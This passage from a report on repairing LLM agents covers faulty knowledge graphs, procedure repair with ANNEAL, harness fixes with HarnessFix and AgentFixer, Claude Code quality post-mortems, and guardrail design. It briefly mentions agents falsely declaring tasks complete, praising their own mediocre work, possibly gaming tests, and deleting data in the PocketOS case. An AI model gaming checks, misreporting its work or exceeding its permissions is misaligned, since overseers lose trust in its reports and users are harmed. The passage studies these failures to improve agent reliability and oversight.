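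## How is a faulty knowledge graph repaired?

In Variant A, the model reasons correctly from an outdated rule, so the shop has to repair the source that supplied the rule. If that source is a knowledge graph, the repair depends on whether the faulty part is a fact or a procedure. In a graph of facts, each link is a statement, such as "opened goods – refund period – 14 days". A graph of procedures lists the actions an agent can take, along with each action's preconditions and expected effects.

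The examples in this table are invented.

| Fault | Example | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Stale link | The graph still gives 30 days for opened goods | Close the old link and add the new one |
| Missing link | Nobody entered a rule for opened goods | Add the link and its source |
| Wrong link | "Not refundable" became "refundable" on import | Replace the link |
| Wrong entity | An order belongs to another customer with the same name | Move the link to the right customer |
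| Missing precondition | The refund procedure doesn't require a check of the delivery date | Add the precondition |

Many faults enter when software turns documents into links. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity, which extraction software may store as a claim that he did. Error rates vary widely. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) puts the share of wrong knowledge in NELL, an older graph built automatically, at about 26%. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), only 2.4% of 6,014 links extracted by a language model were anomalous, mostly because the source text supported them only loosely. Even at that rate, a graph of 100,000 links would contain 2,400 anomalous ones. The figure also excludes links that were correct at first but later became outdated.

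*Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) added false links to test graphs and removed correct ones. Most search methods generally lost accuracy faster when these faults were close to the question's subject than when they were scattered across the graph. A team with limited time should therefore check the links its agents use most.

A graph can produce wrong answers even when its facts are correct. *EvoRAG* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted one system's wrong answers on two sets of questions by cause. Outdated information caused 14.1% of them, irrelevant facts 17.9%, and chains of links too long for the search to follow 20.7%.

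### When the graph is right and the search is wrong

A log records what the agent received, which may differ from what the graph contained. In *SAGE* (2026), the right memory was stored and reachable in 36 of 39 errors on one set of questions about updated facts, but the search ranked it too low to pass on to the model. In one case, a person's health had changed from "Excellent" to "Poor", but the search returned an older entry recording an improvement from "Good" to "Excellent".

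Such errors are common because many systems search by similarity, and a question about the current refund period resembles the old rule as closely as the new one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

Marking old facts doesn't help if the search ignores the marks. Murshed also tested Graphiti, a system that stores an agent's memory as a graph, on 150 facts. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 superseded facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks, and the current fact came first for only 35% of the questions. When Murshed ranked the valid links first, that figure rose to 83%.

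Old versions of a fact can cause wrong answers even when the current version is listed first. Murshed compared two setups that returned the same first result for every question, but one also returned older versions below it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 98% of the questions correctly without the old versions and 33% with them. Showing the year of each fact eliminated the difference. If a team trusts its dates, adding them to the tool's output is a simple repair.

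In Variant A, the investigator should therefore query the graph directly for the rule in force. If she finds version 7 (the 14-day rule), the shop has to repair the search. If she finds only version 6, or version 6 is still marked as current, the shop has to edit the graph.

### From one bad refund to every affected decision

Suppose version 7 took effect at midnight, but nobody entered it, and the agent used version 6 all night. The repair has five steps:

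1. **Follow the provenance back.** Starting from the wrong refund, the investigator finds the policy retrieval and the exact link it returned.
2. **Check the source.** She compares the link with the shop's policy document, since the agent's mistake alone doesn't establish what the right rule is.
3. **Correct the link and keep the old version.** She closes version 6 at midnight and adds version 7 from then on.
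4. **Search forwards.** She lists every decision since midnight that used version 6.
5. **Re-run those decisions.** She applies version 7 to each, without sending real payments, and compares the results.

If the agent used version 6 in 300 decisions that night, perhaps 260 would be the same under the corrected rule, because the goods were unopened or the customer wrote within 14 days. The other 40 are the refunds that weren't due. This rule only compares dates, so a short program can recheck all 300 decisions without the randomness of a language model.

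The first and fourth steps require the log to identify individual links. Kairos, a small prototype described in Singh and Yu's *Validation-Gated Hebbian Learning for Adaptive Agent Memory*, lists the links used in each answer and stores each link's source and version. Pastor's *Building graph-based agentic systems* describes a similar arrangement in a loan-checking system. The system stores each verdict as an entity linked to its reasoning steps, and links those steps to the sections of the regulation they cite. An investigator can then follow the links in either direction. Pastor works for Neo4j, which sells graph databases, so the article is an example of practice rather than evidence that it works.

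In Pastor's system, however, the model chooses which sections to cite for each step, so it could omit a section that influenced it. Recording every link the tool returned is safer for the forward search.

The third step depends on dates. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) proposes storing when a fact became valid, when it stopped being valid and which fact replaced it. Databases can also store when someone recorded the fact. With both kinds of date, the investigator can see that version 7 applied from midnight but was not available to the agent until someone entered it at 9 o'clock. She can also leave out refunds paid before midnight, which were correct under version 6. Overwriting the old rule would erase these distinctions, and Murshed warns against overwriting wherever the history serves as the audit record.

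A missing link is harder to trace to the decisions it affected, because no decision could have cited it. The investigator has to look for searches that returned nothing, or recheck every decision about the affected product.

### Automatic edits to facts

Large graphs have too many links to check by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the edits. One difficulty is recognising when a new fact replaces an old one. In Yadav's test of 98 pairs of statements, contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original (0.812) than duplicates were (0.800), because changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it.

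Yadav's system, MemStrata, uses a fixed rule instead. If two statements have the same subject and relation but different values, it retires the older one. The system correctly answered 95% to 100% of questions about changed facts, compared with 20% to 47% for ordinary retrieval. Yadav tested his own product on short template sentences, so real documents will probably be harder. The rule also fails when two values can be true at once, as when a doctor works at two branches.

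A language model can make broader edits to the graph, but it can also delete unrelated facts. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a method in which a model rereads the stored facts closest to each new fact and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With the model GLM-4.6, the current fact came first in the search results for 95% of questions. With the smaller Qwen model, this fell to 85%, and for 13% of the facts no version appeared in the results. The Qwen model had deleted facts about people whom the new fact didn't mention.

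*DeepRefine* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from users to decide where to look for errors. If the first search doesn't return enough to answer a question, a model explores neighbouring links and judges whether something is missing, wrong or redundant. It then inserts a link, deletes one or replaces an entity. The model's training reward is the quality of the answer from the edited graph minus that of the answer from the original.

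This reward is practical because nobody has a list of perfect edits to learn from. But it measures only the answers, so a false link that happens to produce the right answer would also earn a reward. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) separately measures whether an added link is correct and whether a source passage supports it. An auditor also needs the source to check the next decision that relies on the link.

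EvoRAG, Fu and colleagues' system, changes the priority of a graph's facts but not the facts themselves. After each answer, a language model estimates how much each retrieved chain of links helped or misled, and EvoRAG raises or lowers the scores of that chain's links. It also adds shortcuts across chains that often help. Fu and colleagues compared it with four methods for cleaning a graph. TransE, RotatE and CAGED look for links that don't fit learned patterns, while LLM_Sim uses a language model to judge links.

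| Graph | RGB | MultiHop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 71.0% | 74.0% | 39.0% |
| Cleaned with TransE | 67.7% | 50.1% | 27.7% |
| Cleaned with RotatE | 74.3% | 76.5% | 36.3% |
| Cleaned with CAGED | 73.3% | 76.7% | 29.2% |
| Cleaned with LLM_Sim | 67.3% | 72.1% | 32.8% |
| EvoRAG | 84.0% | 80.3% | 48.2% |

The columns show accuracy on three sets of questions. All four cleaning methods lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, and two lowered it on every set. A team that runs an automatic cleaner over its whole graph may lose more good links than bad ones. EvoRAG did better on all three sets, although Fu and colleagues trained it on questions about the same parts of the graph as the test questions. It also can't repair Variant A properly, because it lowers the 30-day rule's score, which makes the rule less likely to appear but leaves it in the graph.

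### Corrections from users

SAMI, an agent at Georgia Tech, introduces students on an online master's programme to classmates with similar interests. It uses ChatGPT to extract details from their introductory posts and stores these in a knowledge graph. In ten semesters it served more than 11,000 users, who frequently asked for corrections.

Kim, Islam and Goel (2026), in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*, sorted 32 reported issues and designed a repair layer to correct details that the agent had invented, omitted or misunderstood, and details that had since changed. If a student writes "I don't live in New York", the layer compares her message with descriptions of the agent's tasks and picks the task most likely to have caused the error. A language model then uses her stored data and original post to classify the error. A function from a fixed library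 edits the graph, and the agent explains the change to her.

Kim and colleagues tested the repair layer on 20 cases they constructed from real student data. It diagnosed the error correctly in 15 cases and made the right edit in 18, so three edits were right despite a wrong diagnosis. Short messages such as "It's ML for Trading" caused many of the mistakes. In a preliminary test with more detailed messages, all 20 cases succeeded. SAMI was already in use, and Kim and colleagues planned to add the repair layer in spring 2026.

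Students are a good source of facts about themselves. But a customer who insists that opened goods have a 30-day limit has money at stake, and accepting his correction would change the rule for everyone, so a complaint about a shared fact should lead to a check of the source before any edit.

### ANNEAL: repairing a procedure

Hakim, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ANNEAL*, repair graphs of procedures. In their example, an agent tries to book a hotel for 10–12 April, but the booking service rejects the corporate card because the company has blocked such cards from 10 to 15 April. The procedure in the graph requires only an available room and a card. ANNEAL repairs it in six stages:

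1. **Localisation.** ANNEAL scores each of the 12 actions in its graph by how closely it matches the failure, using changes in the recorded state and the tool logs. Hotel booking comes first.
2. **Proposal.** A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the relevant part of the trace and proposes an edit. It may only add a precondition, change an expected effect or update the format of a tool call. Here it adds the precondition that the card isn't blocked on those dates.
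3. **Scoring.** ANNEAL combines four measures of the edit's quality into one number.
4. **Guardrails.** Two independent checks can veto the edit, whatever its score.
5. **Canary runs.** ANNEAL tries the edited procedure on up to eight tasks in a sandbox, where mistakes have no outside effect.
6. **Commit or rollback.** If the edit passes, ANNEAL adds it to the graph, together with its origin, its rationale and instructions for reversing it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

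The score is:

score = 0.40 × plausibility + 0.25 × consistency + 0.25 × utility − 0.10 × risk − budget penalty

Plausibility is based on the probability the language model assigns to the edit, compared with a minimal one. Consistency is 1 if the edited procedure fits the recorded state and the graph's fixed rules, and 0 otherwise. Utility is the share of 20 similar past failures that the edit would have prevented, with partial successes counting half. Risk combines the chance of violating a value rule with the share of the graph affected. The budget penalty applies only when the repair process exceeds its resource limit.

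For the hotel edit, the four values are 0.97, 1, 0.8 and 0.122, which give a score of about 0.826. The paper reports 0.838, which leaves out the deduction for risk. An edit needs a score of at least 0.18 to continue, and a person has to approve it if the score is below 0.5 or the risk is above 0.6. The 0.18 threshold excludes few edits, because consistency alone contributes 0.25.

The value veto stops an edit that would enable a prohibited action or weaken the condition on an obligatory one. The causal veto stops an edit if ANNEAL can't identify its effects well enough or if those effects would spread too far. ANNEAL can also refer such an edit to a person.

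In a full set of eight canary runs, the edit needs a score of 80% to pass, again with partial successes counting half, so it can fail one run and still pass. An edit that broke one task in ten would pass about 81% of the time.

ANNEAL keeps monitoring the edit after committing it. It gives the edit a trust score of (successes + 2) ÷ (tasks + 3) and rolls it back if the score is below 0.3 over ten tasks. A new edit would therefore have to fail at least nine of its first ten tasks to be rolled back. With these settings, an edit that fails half the time would stay in the graph, though a company could set stricter limits.

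### Completed tasks can hide a recurring fault

Hakim and colleagues tested whether old faults returned after a repair. They changed the format that a flight-booking tool or an order tool expected, let the agents encounter the change in early tasks, and introduced it again in six later ones. They compared ANNEAL with two common ways of running an agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting and keeps no memory between tasks, while Reflexion also writes notes on its failures. The table combines three repetitions of each test.

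| Agent | Flights: tasks completed | Flights: later tasks that met the old fault | Orders: tasks completed | Orders: later tasks that met the old fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANNEAL | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ReAct | 94% | 100% | 71% | 83% |
| Reflexion | 100% | 100% | 98% | 72% |

Reflexion completed nearly every order, but in 13 of the 18 later tasks the order call still failed before the agent worked around it. Teams should also count failed calls by type within successful runs. If they looked only at completed tasks, they would conclude that nothing needed repair, but each workaround takes time and may include an unwanted action.

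The gap was smaller when Hakim and colleagues reworded the order tasks. The old fault then recurred in 7 of 18 later tasks with Reflexion and 11 of 18 with ReAct, and still in none with ANNEAL.

These tests suit ANNEAL because the researchers injected a fault that one of its three permitted edits can fix. On ordinary shop tasks, Reflexion completed 98.7%, ANNEAL 94.7% and ReAct 78.7%. ANNEAL never resolved the failures caused by constraints on orders, because its edits couldn't express those constraints. The paper reports 27 runs across all three agents, but only nine of them, with 25 tasks each, used ANNEAL. Nearly all the tests used GPT-4o-mini, although a small repetition with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same result. An edit to one action also doesn't carry over to a similar action with different field names.

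ANNEAL accepted every edit proposed in its ordinary runs and rolled none back, so those runs hardly tested its safeguards. Hakim and colleagues therefore ran six tasks in which the repair had to change how the order tool authenticated the user. ANNEAL referred all six edits to a person instead of committing them, and none of the tasks recovered. With the safeguards off, it committed the first edit and all six tasks succeeded.

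The safeguards worked as intended, but the test included no human reviewer, so it doesn't show how long approval would take or whether a person would recognise a bad edit. All six proposals made the same change, so a company could reduce the delay by grouping identical proposals for a single approval.

### When the edit itself is wrong

A wrong edit to the graph affects every agent that reads it, whereas a mistake in one reasoning step usually affects only one run. Fu and colleagues point out that users' questions often concentrate on the same parts of a shared graph, so one bad link can mislead many users. If someone enters "41 days" instead of "14" for opened goods, the repair will do the shop more harm than the original fault did.

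People can review, version and reverse edits to a graph. A reviewer can compare a link with its source, which is much harder for a fact edited inside a model's weights. Reviewers can also use the forward search, which finds the decisions that relied on a link, to judge how much review an edit needs. A link that agents used in 300 decisions last night needs a second reviewer, while one they used twice this year may not.

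Reversing an edit doesn't undo the refunds that relied on it. ANNEAL, DeepRefine and EvoRAG are designed to improve later answers, and none of them revisits decisions that agents have already made, so the shop itself would have to run the forward search for the "41 days" edit.

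## How are tools, prompts and control flow repaired?

In Variant C of the refund example, the shop's software sent the same payment twice. That fault was in the harness, so a correct policy store would not have helped. The repair has to change a tool, a prompt or the control flow, which is the logic that decides when an agent continues, retries or stops.

In *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a harness developers have to repair. They collected about 57,780 development records, including bug reports, code changes and release notes, from 30 popular open-source agents. A language model sorted the records, and people checked the results. About 45.3% of the records (26,174) concerned the harness, and every project had some such records.

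Most such projects contain a harness but no model of their own, so their records will mainly cover what the developers could change. The 45% figure therefore doesn't mean that the harness causes 45% of failures. The list of flaws, which uses seven layers from an earlier survey, is more informative. The table gives one typical flaw and repair for each layer.

| Harness layer | Typical flaw | Matching repair |
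|---|---|---|
| Execution environment | Data from one task leaks into the next | Restore a clean snapshot before each task |
| Tool interface | A tool accepts badly formed arguments | Validate the arguments before the call runs |
| Context and memory | A condition set early in the run is missing from later prompts | Repeat the condition in each prompt |
| Lifecycle and orchestration | The agent keeps repeating an action that doesn't work | Limit the number of retries |
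| Observability | The trace omits error messages | Log every error and state change |
| Verification and evaluation | A check accepts a result although the required change is missing | Compare the expected state with the actual one |
| Governance and security | The agent can take high-impact actions without approval | Require a person's approval |

The most common flaws were in the tool interface, lifecycle and observability, and 29 of the 30 agents had them. Lifecycle flaws appeared more often in agents built for long tasks.

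### A payment request that never arrived

Chen and colleagues built HarnessFix, a system that uses failed runs to find and repair such flaws. Their main example comes from AppWorld's simulated apps. An agent has to ask someone for $54 for Amazon purchases through the payment app Venmo:

- **Step 3:** The agent reads the documentation for payment requests, which lists the recipient's email address as a required field.
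- **Step 4:** It sends a request with the amount and a description but no email address. The harness catches the resulting error without showing it to the agent, and the step counts as a success.
- **Step 5:** The harness again reports success, although nothing in the app has changed.
- **Step 6:** The agent declares the task complete, and the harness accepts this.

HarnessFix first turns the trace into a structured record that gives each step's status and, in a separate field, its actual effect. Like STRACE, it records how steps depend on each other, using data-flow links for information and control-flow links for the harness's decisions about what to run next. It also connects the steps and links to the code, prompt or settings behind them. Language models do this work, so the links are inferences and can be wrong.

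The diagnosis starts at step 6 and works backwards. The control-flow link from step 5 shows that the harness allowed the agent to finish because the previous status was "success". The effect field shows that no payment request existed, and the data-flow link from step 3 to step 4 reveals the missing email address. HarnessFix assigns the failure to the lifecycle and verification layers because the completion check accepted a status as proof. It also assigns it to the observability layer because the harness hid the error.

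One failed run may be an accident, so HarnessFix groups diagnoses with the same cause before it edits anything. It then writes a repair specification that states what the patch must achieve and what it may change. In this case, the patch must make the error visible and require evidence of a real effect, such as a new payment request in the database, before the agent can finish. The patch may change the agent's core file and the code that records results, but not the task data, the reference answers or the apps' public interfaces, so it can't raise the score by changing the test.

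The patch lets the agent see the error and try again, but the model can still forget the email address. A prompt instruction to "always include the email address" would help only with this kind of request, while the new completion check would also catch other calls that fail silently.

However, a task that only asks for information may change nothing, so requiring a state change would keep the agent from stopping after it has finished. A payment request sent to the wrong person would still leave a record in the database, so the check should also compare the recipient and the amount.

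### HarnessFix's results

Chen and colleagues tested HarnessFix on four benchmarks: GAIA (research questions), SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), AppWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks). For GAIA, HarnessFix learned from failures on 60 tasks and used 30 others to accept or reject patches. The final test used another 60. The corresponding splits were 100/50/100 for SWE-bench Verified, 90/45/90 for AppWorld and 34/17/34 for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

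The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed with GPT-5 mini, averaged over three runs. Meta-Harness, the strongest of the four automatic methods used for comparison, uses earlier versions of the harness code, along with their scores and traces, to search for better versions.

| Benchmark | Initial harness | Prompt-only repair | Meta-Harness | HarnessFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 43.3 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
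| SWE-bench Verified | 45.3 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| AppWorld | 36.7 | 37.4 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 23.5 | 26.5 |

With four other models included, the gains over the initial harness ranged from 5.9 to 18.4 percentage points. The gains over Meta-Harness were smaller, at 2.6 to 5.0 points, but Meta-Harness used 64% to 101% more tokens to produce its repairs.

Some of these differences are only a few tasks. On Terminal-Bench, HarnessFix's 8.9-point gain over the initial harness is three tasks out of 34, and its lead over Meta-Harness is one task. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for its comparisons with other methods. The smallest, 0.00024, is the chance of getting 12 heads in 12 coin tosses, which is consistent with HarnessFix winning all three runs on each of four benchmarks. But repeated runs on the same tasks aren't 12 independent tests.

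Changing only the prompts produced 7.3 of the 18.4 points gained on GAIA and less than one of the 6.3 points gained on AppWorld. That's plausible given the Venmo example, since no prompt can help a model respond to an error that the harness hides. When the researchers removed the predefined repair types and let the system edit the harness freely, it scored 50.6 on GAIA, the same as with prompt-only repair.

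The structured trace made diagnosis much more accurate. Three annotators labelled 20 failed test runs from each benchmark, 80 in all. HarnessFix identified the right step in 55.0% of them from the raw trace, 70.0% with data-flow links, 77.5% with control-flow links as well, and 85.0% with the full record. With the full record, its choice of repair type matched the annotators' in 82.5% of runs, compared with 51.3% from the raw trace.

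The 85% accuracy is far above the quarter to half that other methods achieve on natural failures. The runs or labels may have been easier here, since accuracy was 55% even with the raw trace. The comparison between raw and structured traces is more reliable because it uses the same runs.

### Moving a repaired harness to another model

A company may have to change models when its provider retires one, so it matters whether harness repairs still work with the new model. Chen and colleagues repaired the GAIA harness using GPT-5 mini's failures, then ran it with four other models. In the table, "own repairs" means that HarnessFix repaired the harness for the model being tested.

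| Model | Initial harness | With GPT-5 mini's repairs | With own repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.9 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 63.3 | 72.8 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.4 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

The transferred repairs gained 5.5 to 9.5 points, or roughly 30% to 60% of what each model gained from its own repairs. Some flaws affect any model, such as a document format that the harness can't open, while others matter only if the model tends to make a particular mistake. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a harness learned from past runs transferred selectively to new tasks. A team that switches models should therefore keep its old repairs but expect to diagnose new failures.

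Tool formats can also cause these differences. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor, a coding tool that supports models from several companies, gives each model the edit format it was trained on. OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which list the lines to change, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. Either kind of model can use both formats, but it makes more mistakes and uses more reasoning tokens with the unfamiliar one. Repeated failed edits in a log may therefore come from the tool's format rather than a weak model.

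### Repairing a tool

A tool's description is part of the prompt, so rewording it can change the agent's behaviour without any change to the tool's code. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives an example from the launch of Claude's web search. Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. Anthropic corrected this by improving the tool's description.

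The company advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, explaining any special formats and terms. Parameters should have unambiguous names, such as "user_id" instead of "user", and the tool should enforce the required format. Error messages should explain what to change instead of giving only a code.

The table applies this advice to the refund agent, with invented examples. The last row uses a repair from HarnessFix's list.

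| What the trace shows | Flaw in the tool | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters a customer's name in a field called "user" | The name is ambiguous | Call the field "customer_id" and give an example |
| It requests a refund of 24,000 instead of 240 | The tool doesn't specify dollars or cents | Name the unit and reject amounts above the price |
| It receives "Error 422" and repeats the same call | The message doesn't explain the problem | Return "Delivery date missing. Look up the order first." |
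| It changes an order when it only meant to read it | One tool does both | Provide separate tools for reading and changing orders |

Separate tools also make retries safer, because the harness can repeat a read after a timeout without changing anything.

Argument validation would have caught the missing email address in the Venmo example before the request went out. It can't catch arguments that are wrong but correctly formatted, so the $240 request in Variant B would pass.

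A tool's output may also need repair. Anthropic found that replacing long random identifiers with readable names or simple numbers made Claude more accurate at retrieving information. If a tool returns an entire address book, the agent has to read all of it to find one contact, so a search tool works better. Too many tools with overlapping purposes can distract an agent.

Anthropic suggests giving an agent the transcripts of test runs and letting it rewrite the tools. The company says this improved its internal tools beyond the versions its experts had written, and that it checked the results on held-out tasks. But it warns that what agents leave out of their feedback can matter more than what they include, so it advises developers to also read the raw tool calls and returns.

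### Deciding which tool errors are bugs

An agent working on a large codebase will produce many failed calls, and not all of them need a repair. Cursor's team treats any error of an unknown kind as a bug in the harness. It sorts the errors it expects by cause:

- **InvalidArguments** and **UnexpectedEnvironment** cover mistakes by the model and contradictions in its context, such as an attempt to read a file that doesn't exist.
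- **ProviderError** covers outages at outside services, such as web search.
- **UserAborted** and **Timeout** cover calls that a user stopped or that ran too long.

The categories still don't identify the cause of an error. A text search may time out because the search tool is slow, or because the codebase is huge and the model wrote an inefficient query. Cursor therefore calculates a normal error rate for each combination of tool and model, and sends an alert when expected errors rise well above it. For unknown errors, it sends an alert as soon as the rate for any tool exceeds a fixed limit.

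Heule and Katz report that a focused effort cut unexpected tool errors tenfold and made every tool at least 99% reliable, with many reaching 99.9%. These are the company's own figures. If calls fail independently, a session with 100 calls has a 63% chance of at least one failure at 99% reliability (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), compared with about 10% at 99.9%. The agent can often correct itself, but failed calls may lead to worse decisions later as they accumulate.

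### Repairing formats and examples with AgentFixer

An agent can give a sensible answer that still stops the run because the next component can't read it, typically because a field is missing or the JSON (a structured text format that programs use to exchange data) is malformed. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues at IBM, 2026) attributes nearly 38% of task failures in production agent systems to such parsing problems.

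AgentFixer has 15 checks for prompts, inputs and outputs, and two tools that search for root causes. Mulian and colleagues used it on CUGA, an IBM system in which several agents share a task. In one case, they found that the prompt used the name "available_apps" for a field that was named "applications" in the input. They also found faults within the prompts, including worked examples that contradicted the instructions.

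The repairs were mostly simple. They made the names consistent, corrected the examples, and added instructions that tied each plan to the required format. They also made the parser more tolerant, so that it tries to repair any text that fails the strict format. Guessing at a repair is reasonable for a search query but risky for a payment, where a wrong guess could change the amount. The paper says the new parser made the system more robust but gives no figures for its effect.

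Mulian and colleagues tested the revised prompts on 204 tasks that involve using the software platform GitLab through a browser.

| Model | Solved in at least one of three attempts | Average per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% → 52% | 41% → 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% → 46% | 32% → 35% |
| Mistral Medium | 35% → 42% | 30% → 34% |

The average matters more to a company that runs each task once, and it rose by only three or four points. In the paper's task-by-task comparison, Llama 4 solved 12 tasks after the repairs that it had failed before, but it also failed 4 that it had previously solved. These are older models, and newer ones may make fewer formatting mistakes.

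AgentFixer's individual checks are too sensitive to serve as a repair list. They raised issues in 64% to 88% of model calls, and many of these caused no failure. Comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task explained the failure better in 12 of 26 pairs and equally well in the other 14, by the researchers' own judgement.

In one pair, the agent had to work out how many days remained on a Spotify subscription. Analysis of the failed run alone attributed the error to the component that writes the final answer. Comparing the pair showed that the code had rounded the number incorrectly, so repairing the component that writes the answer would not have fixed it.

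### Stopping too early and going in circles

LangChain, a company that sells tools for building and monitoring agents, reports that it raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness (Trivedy, 2026, *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*). The model was GPT-5.2-Codex throughout. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the agent completed about 12 more.

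The traces showed that the agent most often failed by writing a solution, rereading its own code, deciding that it looked right and stopping. LangChain made several changes:

- **A checking routine.** The prompt tells the agent to plan, build, run tests and compare the result with the original task.
- **A reminder before finishing.** A hook intercepts the agent when it tries to stop and tells it to check its work against the task.
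- **Loop detection.** Another hook counts how often the agent edits each file and suggests a different approach after too many edits. Some traces contained more than ten small variations on the same failed solution.
- **Information at the start.** The harness lists the available folders and programs, so the agent doesn't have to search for them.
- **Time management.** The agent receives warnings about the time limit and uses the highest reasoning setting only for planning and final checks.

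The agent scored 53.9% with the highest reasoning setting throughout, because it often ran out of time, and 63.6% with the next setting down. Part of the overall gain therefore reflects the benchmark's time limits, which everyday coding work often lacks. Trivedy mentions no separate test tasks, so LangChain may have tuned the harness to the same tasks it used for the reported score. HarnessFix's smaller gain on Terminal-Bench is better evidence in this respect, because it was measured on tasks that weren't used in the repair.

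LangChain's reminder relies on the agent to check its own work. Anthropic has found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person can see that it's mediocre. HarnessFix's completion check for AppWorld is stricter because it looks for a record in the database. A direct check is the better repair when the harness can verify the outcome, as with a payment or a booking. A reminder is more useful for work that no simple program can judge.

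Control-flow repairs can also become obsolete. Trivedy expects loop detection to become unnecessary as models improve. Heule and Katz report that Cursor has already removed most of its early safeguards, such as a limit on how many tools the agent could call in one turn. Developers can more easily decide when to remove a repair if they record which failure and which model led to it.

### When a model only seems to have got worse

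In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributed the complaints to three product changes. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes the company as saying that the models themselves had not regressed.

| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
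| 4 March: lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorter waits | Claude seemed less intelligent to users | April |
| 26 March: clear old reasoning once when a user returns after an hour | Faster responses on return | A bug cleared it again at every turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made its choices | 10 April |
| 16 April: limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | Less wordy answers | Coding performance fell by 3% in Anthropic's tests | 20 April |

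All three changes were meant as improvements. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic could not reproduce at first. According to InfoQ (2026), the company's staff were using different versions of the product, the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop.

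InfoQ reports that an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. The post-mortem doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms match closely. Her logs could show that the behaviour had changed, but not what caused the change. To explain the second change, an investigator would need the exact prompts sent to the model, where the earlier reasoning was missing.

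The changes didn't affect Anthropic's API, which developers use to call its models directly. An investigator could therefore have run the same tasks through the API with an unchanged harness. Normal results would have suggested that the fault was in the product rather than the model.

That test would have been less useful in August 2025, when the faults lay in the software that runs Claude on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped:

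- **Misrouted requests.** Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic.
- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely text probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- **A compiler bug.** The software that selects the next piece of text sometimes dropped the most probable option.

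A customer can't repair any of these bugs, and editing prompts or tools would only have added changes to undo later. Comparing results from the same model on another cloud service could have helped, because the second and third bugs affected only Anthropic's own service. The comparison would have taken many runs, since most requests still worked normally.

Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read, making the bugs harder to reproduce.

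An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler bug. Anthropic added it in December 2024 after noticing that the most probable option sometimes disappeared. In August 2025, its engineers corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug.

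## How are guardrails and permissions repaired?

Better prompts and tools reduce mistakes, but some wrong actions will still reach the guardrails. In Variants A and B of the refund example, the guardrail let the payment through because it relied on the limit quoted in the model's reasoning. To repair a guardrail, a team has to know what kind it is and whether it missed a bad action or blocked a good one.

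The table shows four common kinds, with invented examples from the shop. A classifier is a model that scores text or actions by how harmful they look.

| Guardrail | Where it sits | How it can miss a bad action | How it can block a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed permission rule | In code, between the tool call and the tool | The rule covers card payments, but the agent pays in store credit | A $200 cap stops a valid $240 refund |
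| Classifier | On the user's message, the model's output, a tool call or the whole run | A fraudulent request looks ordinary | An honest but angry complaint looks like fraud |
| Approval by a person | At a pause before the action | A tired reviewer approves everything | The reviewer is away and the customer gets no answer |
| Limits on network and credentials | Outside the agent's software, in the network or the accounts it uses | The payment account also allows transfers to suppliers | The agent can't reach the courier's website to confirm a delivery |

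Rules and classifiers work only on calls that pass through them, but limits on credentials still apply when an agent finds a way around the rules and classifiers. In the PocketOS case, an access token that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion, whatever the model did.

Li and colleagues point out that this kind of harm doesn't require an attacker, because an agent can misread a vague request and act on it with all the user's privileges. Add-ons also inherit the privileges of the software that runs the agent. Repairing permissions therefore often means removing access the agent never needed.

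### What the log shows when a guardrail fails

| In the log | What the investigator finds | What went wrong | Where to start the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check allowed the action | The action did harm | The check missed it | The rule or the data it uses |
| There is no entry from the check | The action did harm | The check never ran | Its coverage |
| The check blocked the action | The action was legitimate | False alarm | The rule's conditions and exceptions |
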